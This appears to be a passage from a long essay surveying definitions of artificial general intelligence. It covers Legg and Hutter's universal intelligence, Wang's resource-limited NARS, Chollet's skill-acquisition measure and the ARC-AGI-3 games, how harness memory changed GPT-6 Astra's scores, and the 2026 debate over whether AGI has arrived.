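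Wang replies that all the intelligence tests he knows of have a time limit, explicit or not. He also objects that AIXI works by examining every possibility, which people don't usually consider intelligent. Faster computers will not make his condition obsolete, because there will always be problems too large for them.

The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, which Wang doesn't propose. He cares about what a system has to do because of its limits. AIXI never has to choose what to think about, what to forget or when to stop, so its equations don't help a designer with these decisions. But Wang's definition has the awkward consequence that a machine with a perfect method for every problem it met, and enough time to use it, would not count as intelligent. Wang can say that no such machine could exist in an open world, but that makes the definition depend on a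 fact about the world.

Computable approximations are the best answer to Wang's objection that AIXI is no use to designers. Hutter himself described one that considers only programs up to a chosen length and running time, but it is still far too slow to be practical. With programs of up to 100 bits, it would have to run about 10³⁰ of them before each action.

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a version that needs much less computation. They replaced the set of all programs with a family of simple models that predict what comes next from recent events, and exhaustive planning with a random sample of possible futures. The same program learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without knowing the rules beforehand. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, 2026) goes further and treats the training of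 language models on large amounts of text as a resource-limited approximation to the same ideal.

These results show that a theory that assumes no limits can inspire programs that work within limits, but not that the theory explains how they do so. Veness and colleagues chose the family of models and the number of futures to sample, while NARS has to divide its time among competing tasks as they arrive. Other reinforcement learning researchers have moved closer to Wang's position. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) examines the hypothesis that the world is always bigger than the agent. If so, the agent can't settle on a final solution and has to keep adapting to make the best use of its limited capacity.

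### What has to resemble a brain

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a machine doesn't have to resemble a brain. Any agent, including a person, is scored only on the rewards it receives. Legg and Hutter explicitly disregard whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, so their measure is open to Block's objection. Leike and Hutter point out that a table listing what AIXI would do in its first *k* steps would score almost as well as AIXI, if *k* is large enough and later rewards count for very little. Wang can exclude the table because it contains every answer it will need and so never has to work with insufficient knowledge.

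Wang requires only an abstract similarity between machines and people. A machine's behaviour should depend on its experience in the way that a person's behaviour depends on theirs. Since a computer has different experiences, it should behave differently, and Wang sees no reason to expect it to pass for human. Like a brain, it has more to do than it has time for, but it doesn't need neurons.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a requirement that any theory of general intelligence be descriptive for humans and normative for computers. It should explain how people think and specify how machines ought to work. AIXI is only normative, since nobody supposes that people weigh every possible program, and many theories in psychology are only descriptive.

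Wang's theory is an attempt to do both, and he uses it to reinterpret some well-known human errors. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The logical answer is E and 7, since only those cards could break the rule, but many people choose E and 4. Wang argues that this is reasonable for a system that treats general statements as more or less well supported, because a vowel behind the 4 would be evidence for the rule. NARS reproduces several biases of this kind.

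Almost any mistake can be made to look sensible afterwards, so Wang's explanation would be more convincing if it predicted something new, such as how people's choices change when they have more time or know that a single exception disproves the rule.

The two definitions also lead to different views of what might lie beyond human intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a continuum from human-level AGI through superintelligence to an endpoint like AIXI. Wang thinks that once people understand the principle of intelligence well enough to build it into a machine, the machine may surpass them at solving certain problems but will still follow a principle they understand. He therefore rejects the idea of a kind of intelligence completely beyond human comprehension.

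### General over what?

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence covers every computable environment, a far wider range than the problems people deal with. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that humans are highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

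Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent chess and airliners.

LeCun answered by calculating that brains can carry out only a vanishingly small share of possible simple visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, a simple visual task amounts to giving a yes-or-no answer to every possible pattern. With three fibres, there are 2³ = 8 patterns and 2⁸ = 256 ways of answering them, so 256 possible tasks. With a million fibres, there are 2^(2^1,000,000). LeCun estimated that 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits would be enough to describe all the connections in a brain, so brains can differ in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵)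 ways, which is far fewer than the number of tasks.

The arithmetic is right, but by the same measure every computer would be extremely specialised too. Nearly all of these tasks have no pattern, so describing one requires listing the answer to every input. LeCun's calculation counts each of them equally. Legg and Hutter's formula gives almost no weight to a task that takes 2^1,000,000 bits to describe, so failing at it barely lowers an agent's score. Whether people are general depends partly on which way of counting one prefers.

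Generality also depends on resources. LeCun agreed that a person with unlimited pens and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but said people would be hopelessly slow at most computations. Hassabis, like Legg and Hutter, sets resource limits aside, while LeCun, like Wang, insists on them. Neither standard helps much in identifying intelligent systems. No physical machine could pass LeCun's test. An ordinary laptop can run any program given enough time and memory, so Hassabis's version depends on the ability to learn. A useful claim about generality has to specify a range of tasks and the time available for learning them.

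LeCun has since proposed giving up AGI as a goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Judah Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues recommend aiming for systems that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also take on useful tasks that people cannot. They want such systems to specialise, and they emphasise how quickly a system can learn a new skill.

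This proposal is close to Wang's interest in what a system can learn to do, and to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. But Wang's definition doesn't require a machine to outperform anyone. The proposal also has the same difficulty as definitions based on economically valuable work, because someone must decide which tasks are important.

### The charge of physics envy

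Critics of the principle type sometimes accuse its supporters of "physics envy", the wish for a few elegant laws in a subject too messy to have them. Wang traces this doubt to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who saw the mind as a large collection of different mechanisms. If Minsky was right, a single formula would either leave out most of what matters or be too general to help engineers much.

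Building a system that everyone recognises as intelligent would not fully confirm a proposed principle of intelligence, because the system might succeed for unrelated reasons. It would be better to test whether the principle explains the system's behaviour. Wang says that attention, forgetting and association all result from how NARS allocates its resources, rather than being programmed separately. Researchers could check whether NARS matches human data on all three with the same settings throughout. They could also test Wang's expectation that NARS does better than conventional programs when deadlines are unpredictable and tasks unfamiliar, and worse when a good method is already available. Published demonstrations of NARS, such as learning simple video games, are too small to settle the question.

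Legg and Hutter's definition needs a different test. Researchers could choose several ordinary programming languages in advance, use each to generate environments, and check whether the same agents score highest. They could start from the prototype in Legg and Veness's *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which scores agents on environments made from randomly generated programs. If the rankings agreed and also predicted how well the agents did on new problems, the definition's dependence on the reference machine would matter much less in practice than in theory.

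Language models give some support to the view that intelligence rests on simple principles, because training a network to predict the next piece of text has produced a wide range of abilities. But people wrote the text, so some of the messiness that Minsky had in mind may have entered through the data. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya et al., 2024) removed this source by training networks on the output of randomly generated programs. The networks learned ways of predicting that carried over to other kinds of sequence. This supports the idea that general prediction can come from a simple principle, though predicting a sequence is much easier than deciding what to do.

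## Efficiency at learning new tasks

Wang and LeCun both judge a system by what it can learn to do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet turned this idea into a formula and a test. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that nobody prepared it for. He measures this efficiency over a stated range of tasks, which he calls the scope.

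### Why skill is not intelligence

Like Wang, Chollet points out that a machine can match a person's skill at chess without having the person's ability to learn. Its programmers can build in knowledge of the game, as Deep Blue's did, or give it a vast amount of practice. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill in either way, but that neither method helps the machine with a different task.

His example of skill gained through massive amounts of practice is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, some players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can usually do well with an unfamiliar character on the first try.

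Chollet separates the process of learning from its product. In his terms, an "intelligent system" produces "skill programs", which do the tasks. An engineer who solves a puzzle and writes the solution as a program has used intelligence, but the program itself is not intelligent. Similarly, a pocket calculator is a skill program for arithmetic that its designers used their intelligence to produce.

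### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

For a single task, the core of Chollet's formula is

score = value × skill × GD / (P + E)

Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach. The other terms all refer to the solution, which is the shortest program that reaches this level. Chollet measures them with Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do for environments.

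- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts to practise.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that practice offers, divided by the length of the solution. If the system fails to absorb something and needs to see it again, it counts again.
- GD stands for generalisation difficulty. Take the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice, together with the system as it was at the start. GD is the share of the solution that one would still have to add.

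The full score averages this over possible courses of practice and all tasks in scope. Practice that never produces the required skill adds nothing to the score.

Suppose two systems learn to multiply two-digit numbers, and both end up getting 95 per cent of problems right. The first needs 10 worked examples and the second needs 100. Say that the solution is 100 bits long, that each system starts with 20 of those bits, and that every example offers 8 useful bits. The first system absorbs everything, so its experience is 80 bits and E is 0.8. The second absorbs only a tenth of what each example offers, so it has to receive 800 bits and its E is 8. If GD is 0.4 for both, and we set value and skill to 1, the scores are

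First: 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4

Second: 0.4 / (0.2 + 8) ≈ 0.05

Both would get the same mark on a multiplication test, but the first is about eight times as intelligent on Chollet's measure. The calculator and Block's lookup table both score roughly zero because they contain the whole solution from the start, so their generalization difficulty (GD) is zero.

Generalisation difficulty, the least familiar of the three terms, arises when the simplest rule that fits past examples isn't enough to handle new ones. In Chollet's illustration, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

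Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests and says that other definitions may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it.

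The formula also counts only information, so a system that learned multiplication from ten examples would still get 0.4 even if it needed a year of computing to do it. Chollet mentions computing power, time, energy and risk as other things a system might use efficiently, but leaves them out. Wang would disagree with leaving out time, because he considers coping with too little of it part of intelligence.

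### What people are born knowing

To compare a machine with a person fairly, a tester has to know what each of them started with. Chollet therefore places the similarity between human and machine in a short list of innate assumptions. He takes the list from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which has four parts:

- The world contains objects that hold together, continue to exist and affect one another by contact.
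- Some objects are agents, which pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and an inside and outside.

People share most of these assumptions with other animals, so sharing them is a much weaker resemblance to people than a copy of the brain or a match on DeepMind's ten faculties. The machine may learn by any method. Chollet leaves human ways of learning off the list because they are the intelligence he wants to measure. He also leaves out reflexes, such as a baby's grasp, because they are too closely tied to the human body.

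Test designers can use the same list to decide what to leave out. A puzzle that uses words, arrows or pictures of cats gives an advantage to anyone who has already learned about them. Chollet goes further and says that nobody should use such a test on a system with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. This rule is hard to apply to language models because they have already learned from a large part of what people have written, so designers can only try to make that knowledge useless on the test.

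Chollet considers only tasks that matter to people, and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that any two methods of solving problems do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can do better than chance only by suiting some problems more than others. The theorem doesn't show that human intelligence is narrow, because the problems in our universe are not a random sample of all possible ones. For evidence that it is narrow, Chollet points to how people do on particular problems. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. They solve two-dimensional puzzles well, have more trouble with three-dimensional ones, and can hardly solve four-dimensional ones.

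Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and scores on tests of these abilities would correlate, but this doesn't mean the human body is suited to the surface of Venus. Intelligence could have other scopes, but he thinks human tasks are the only ones we can currently assess meaningfully. He therefore uses "general" to mean general across human concerns, and treats generality as a matter of degree.

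### From grids to games

Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 tasks shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to slide a red shape until it touches a blue one. The test-taker gets a new grid and has to draw the result. Every task has a different rule. Chollet kept 200 tasks private so that developers could not solve them in advance and program in the answers.

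The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks, mostly by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition score was 53.5 per cent. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has tasks that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds, and that year's winner solved 24 per cent of them. These scores leave out much of what Chollet wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost more than a thousandfold.

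Developers could also train a model to be skilled at the puzzles, even though the test tasks are private. They can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the results. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suggests that this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, sends the grids to models as numbers that stand for colors. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had neither given the color code nor named the test.

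In 2019, Chollet pointed out that marking each answer right or wrong doesn't show how much experience a system needed. He suggested letting the test-taker ask for new examples, try answers and receive feedback, then scoring it on how much feedback it used.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third test, which the foundation launched in March 2026, comes close to that suggestion. It consists of 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numerals, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

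Players get no instructions. A language model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. It has to find out what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

ARC Prize scores each level that a system completes by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the system needed, then squaring the result. If the person took 10 actions, a system that took 20 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that took 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

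Suppose a system matches the person on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 ≈ 47 per cent

although it completed 80 per cent of the levels. The squaring is meant to penalise a system that tries everything until something works.

The test uses the number of actions as a proxy for the experience term in Chollet's formula. It counts only moves that affect the game, not thinking. It has no separate measure of priors or generalisation difficulty, and the unfamiliar games are meant to control for both.

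ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public paid to try each game finished it. It dropped games that fewer people finished. The number of actions to beat comes from the middle of the range among people who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI later estimated from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

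At launch, the best language model scored 0.5 per cent on the private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the highest verified score was still only 1.5 per cent on 30 June. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

### What each harness keeps

A language model playing one of these games receives a new request for every move, and it has only the information about earlier moves that the harness includes in that request.

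OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness of the time deleted the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with "compaction", which summarises a long history. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI was testing its own product on the easier games, but it used the same model in both runs.

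ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own methods of managing memory, which for Astra preserve the hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. Suppose Astra works out on its twelfth move that a door opens only when two blocks match. That reasoning is still available later under the Provider Adapter, but under the Standard harness Astra might have to discover the rule again unless it wrote it down.

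| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent even with reasoning off, when there should be little reasoning to preserve. Keeping a fuller record of the game may matter just as much.

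### Does the memory belong to the system?

Burnell and colleagues argue for testing whole systems, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how the parts of a system work, and the parts may be impossible to separate. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product performs in use. They add that the human brain, too, has connected parts with different functions.

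This argument is strong in Astra's case. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and sells them that way. The people who set the human standard also remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. Chollet's formalism also supports the argument. His intelligent system has an internal state that it updates after each step of practice, so a harness that deletes part of this state changes the learner.

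One argument for the Standard harness is that it makes models' scores easier to compare. If every company supplies its own memory system, a higher score may reflect better engineering around the model. Outsiders also can't read the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so they can't check what it contributes. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. Deciding what to write down is a useful ability, and Astra seems to be much worse at it than at the games.

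Burnell and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with their position, which is that if a model's intelligence depends on its harness, then a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system has no internet access, but only search skill if it can look up the answer. The researchers require, at a minimum, that people get the same tools as the model.

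A calculator does part of the task, though, while a memory of earlier reasoning contains only what the system has already seen or worked out. In Chollet's terms, a harness with strategies for particular games adds priors, and a fair measure would count them against the system. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a harness that researchers at Duke University built around Claude Opus 4.6 while working with three of the public games. On a variant of one other game, it raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another the score stayed at 0. General-purpose memory adds much less knowledge of any particular game.

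On this reasoning, Astra's memory is part of the system, and the 99.9 per cent comes from conditions closer to those of the human testers. But the score is for OpenAI's system, so it is comparable only with scores for other systems that use their own memory. TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness, when the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent.

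ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra built separate programs to find routes, fight and predict patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

In April the foundation planned to use no harness for official scores because, it said, a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". It now publishes both Standard and Provider Adapter results and labels them. It had also expected the best general ideas from outside harnesses to end up in the companies' products, which would again change what counts as part of the system.

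### Human parity on a narrow test

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

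Astra was efficient in its use of actions but not of money. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if the set still had the 55 games it had at launch. The human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It states that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and had warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games in its benchmark have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn. A nursing student, for example, learns from other people over several years, in situations where it isn't always clear what counts as success.

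*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raised a similar objection before Astra's release, warning that the ARC tests might measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. The choice of priors is also narrow. Chollet mentions social intuition among the things people may be born with, but the games involve it only where an object seems to pursue a goal. The list of priors is not settled either. Counting was one of the four areas of Core Knowledge in 2019, but the list for ARC-AGI-3 includes basic physics and doesn't mention number. The designers also discarded games that people found too hard, so the test covers only tasks that people find fairly easy.

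These objections count more against the tests than against the definition. Someone who accepts Chollet's definition could use other tests, including one he suggested. A developer would train a system on one commercial video game, and an examiner would then measure how much practice the system needed to master related games that the developer had never seen.

Chollet also wanted evidence that success on his puzzles predicts success elsewhere. He hoped that a machine that could solve them at a human level could learn a wide range of useful tasks from a few demonstrations. But he warned that this hope might prove as mistaken as Newell's in 1973 that progress in computer chess would bring progress in general abilities. Researchers could test this by checking whether the systems that learn these games in the fewest actions also need the least practice to learn an unfamiliar language or a new job.

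## Why the definitions are hard to compare

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the first AGI. Three days later, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. Huang had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

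Neither man said what he meant by AGI. Brockman told reporters that he personally thought Astra qualified. But according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*, he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI's launch materials do not formally claim that Astra is AGI.

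### One system under many definitions

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* under its own name on 10 September 2026. The report compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's. These range from conversation to housework, such as the "coffee test", in which a machine has to go into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

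The society says there is no generally accepted test of AGI. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, it finds that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is AGI. It separates direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable test. The table below combines some of its findings with other people's verdicts.

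| Standard | Evidence about Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Results from earlier GPT models | Not tested directly |
| Lovelace Test | Results from earlier GPT models | Not tested directly |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness | Nearly full marks with one harness, which ARC Prize does not treat as proof of AGI |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | One or two successes, by Marcus's count | Falls short of the eight required |
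| OpenAI's charter | 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use, 41.4 per cent on a test of automating workflows | Undecided, because these scores do not compare Astra with workers |
| Forrester's stages of AGI | Some ability to learn, collaborate and build tools | "Competent" AGI |

Earlier models did well at the imitation game, so Astra probably could too, but developers can change how a model talks from one version to the next. The Lovelace Test was meant to detect creativity. A machine passes if it originates something that its designers cannot explain by its design. The designers of a large language model may be unable to explain an output simply because the network is hard to understand, so it is unclear what passing would prove.

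Astra has not shown that it can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, but it has not failed at this either, because a language model can't attempt it without a robot. Whether this counts against Astra depends on whether a definition of AGI includes physical tasks. Predictions about AI often used to include such tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car.

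The definitions in the table differ most in how much they require. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up their ten tasks for a bet. Some are modest, such as following the plot of a new film, but others require writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize or making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports Marcus as saying that Astra meets only one or two of the criteria.

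The consultancy Forrester objects that several of the tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list look more like superintelligence. Most people could not write a prize-winning book, so the list is a poor test of whether a machine matches an ordinary person. Forrester's own standard, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, is much more lenient. Its analysts accept that Astra's learning lasts only for a session, that its collaboration is unreliable and that it needs close supervision. This standard may be too lenient, because an employee who forgot every lesson at the end of the day would not seem competent in most jobs.

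### The claim that human-level AI is already here

Before Astra existed, some researchers had already concluded that AI has human-level intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February. The four, who come from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, concluded that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

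The University of California's summary by Johnson gives the main steps of the argument:

1. People judge one another's general intelligence from growing evidence, without a single decisive test.
2. The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving problems at PhD level in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery.
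3. Leading language models already meet the first two tiers.
4. Few people ever reach the third, and general intelligence doesn't have to exceed human ability, so machines need not reach it either.
5. By the standards that we apply to people, these models are therefore generally intelligent.

A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A system may handle many kinds of problem, and so be general, without being able to do most jobs, which OpenAI's charter requires of AGI. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, makes a related complaint that treating AGI as good performance across many tasks weakens the term, which originally stressed open-ended learning. The preprint *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* argues that success at individual tasks, however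 impressive, is not enough evidence of general intelligence.

The first step of the argument is more doubtful than it looks. When a student wins an olympiad medal, we can safely assume that she also remembers yesterday and could learn a new card game. Nobody tests her on these things because nearly everyone can do them. We cannot assume the same of a machine that wins the medal. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and zero for storing new memories. Giving people and machines the same test therefore does not hold them to the same standard, because the examiner relies on background knowledge about people that does not apply to machines. Language models also train on huge numbers of written problems and solutions, which affects what their answers are evidence of.

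Chen and colleagues could reply that some people with severe amnesia cannot form new memories, yet we still regard them as intelligent. This is a good reason not to require memory for intelligence, but it does not help a machine meet OpenAI's definition, which is about work.

### What the definitions compare

The table lists the choices behind the main definitions and research programmes. "Unit" is the smallest thing each one usually distinguishes, and "system" is what it counts as part of the machine.

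| Case | What must be similar | Unit | Scope | System | Accepted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | The internal process of a particular brain | Often neurons or their parts | Everything that the brain does | The brain, linked to a simulated body | Matching activity and behaviour |
| Whole Brain Architecture | The arrangement of brain circuits and their jobs | A uniform circuit | Human-like thought and action | Software modules connected like brain regions | Fit with anatomy and with the effects of brain damage |
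| Common Model of Cognition | Memories, control and the cycle that links them | Five components | Human-like minds | The fixed architecture | Timing, errors and brain scans |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The abilities of a well-educated adult | Ten components, with smaller tasks inside them | Mental abilities, without motor skills | The AI without a body | A score of 100 |
| Burnell and colleagues | Performance on each faculty | Ten faculties, with smaller abilities inside them | Cognition, including control of movement | The whole product, with its built-in tools | Percentiles in a sample of adults |
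| Turing's game | Typed conversation | A conversation | Anything that people can discuss in writing | The hidden witness | Interrogators' mistakes |
| Levels of AGI | The results that skilled people get | A task | Cognitive tasks that people value | A system, whether or not anyone has put it to work | Percentiles among skilled adults |
| OpenAI's charter | Results at work, which must be better than people's | A kind of work | Most economically valuable work | Highly autonomous systems, possibly more than one | Comparison with human workers |
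| Chen and colleagues | Competence in many fields | A kind of achievement | Human-level thinking | A language model | Tiers of increasingly hard achievements |
| Legg and Hutter | Nothing specifically human | An environment | Every computable environment | An agent with no limit on time or memory | Expected reward |
| Wang | How behaviour depends on experience | A small step of reasoning | Any task that the system can take in | A finite agent working in real time | Change in skill with experience |
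| Chollet | Innate assumptions, for a fair comparison with people | A task | Human concerns | The learner, as opposed to the programs it produces | Skill gained for a given amount of experience |

Definitions that are alike in one respect often differ in another. Turing's imitation game and Levels of AGI both ignore what happens inside a machine. But perfect arithmetic would make a machine lose Turing's game, where it has to pass as human, and would help it reach a higher level in Levels of AGI, which rates how well it performs tasks compared with people.

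### Mount Lu, the elephant and the roads to Rome

Many researchers would like to see these definitions as parts of a common effort, and Wang describes two versions of this hope. In the first, all roads lead to Rome, so brain modellers and people who build practical tools are taking different routes to the same machine. In the second, researchers are like the blind men who each feel a different part of an elephant, and their findings can be combined.

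Wang prefers an image from the eleventh-century Chinese poet Su Shi, who wrote that Mount Lu looks like a range from one direction and "a cliff from the side". Each is a view of the whole mountain, so the two can't be joined together like an elephant's leg and trunk. Wang argues that structure, behaviour, capability, function and principle are likewise separate ways of generalising from human intelligence. Designing a machine around one of them usually leads to different decisions than designing it around another. He concludes that the five are different research fields that partly overlap and share the name "AI" for historical reasons.

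The image fits builders better than surveyors, who can combine different views of a mountain into one map because the views are all consistent. Suppose a sculptor models Mount Lu using only a picture of the range. The model may match that picture perfectly and still lack the cliff at the side. Another sculptor, working from a picture of the cliff, may get the range wrong. The two sculptors would then have made different things, even though both were modeling the same mountain.

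#### Checking the claim against Wang's notation

Wang's notation can be used to check this argument, though the analysis here is not his own. A structure definition requires similar percepts (P), internal states (S) and actions (A), whereas a behaviour definition requires only similar percepts and actions. Any machine that meets the structure condition therefore also meets the behaviour condition. If the percepts and actions also match moment by moment, the machine gives similar solutions to similar problems, so it meets the capability condition for every problem that came up. On paper, the three goals therefore look more like stages on one path than separate perspectives on intelligence.

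Two systems that match at a detailed level of description also match at a coarser one, but the reverse does not hold. Block's lookup table could match a person's conversation without sharing any of the person's internal states, and a calculator can match a person's answer without matching the other things the person does.

A principle definition requires a machine's behaviour to depend on its experience in the same general way that a human's does. If the machine's experience is also similar to a human's, its behaviour should be similar, unless small differences in experience have large effects.

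Wang's case for incompatible goals therefore rests on the practical difficulty of giving a machine experiences like a person's (Pᶜ ≈ Pᴴ), not on the definitions alone. The structure condition assumes this similarity, but copying a brain does not provide it, which is why Wang objects to brain emulation. A copied brain connected to a microphone and a keyboard would soon have very different percepts from the original.

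Another practical problem is that the definitions call for conflicting design decisions. An engineer who wants a machine to behave like a person should let it make mistakes in arithmetic, while one who wants correct answers should prevent them. Wang says that no single system can satisfy all the definitions equally well. Language models weaken this argument because the same model can behave differently on request, as GPT-4.5 did in Jones and Bergen's experiment, so a user could have it imitate a person for one task and do useful work for another.

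A model that imitates human arithmetic mistakes may give the answer a person would get by forgetting to carry a digit, without forgetting anything itself, so it would still fail a definition that requires human-like internal states. Engineers also have limited time and money, so Wang's advice that a project should have one primary goal is sensible. But "incompatible" is too strong a word for goals that one machine could achieve together, or that follow from one another under the right conditions.

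### Where the comparisons break down

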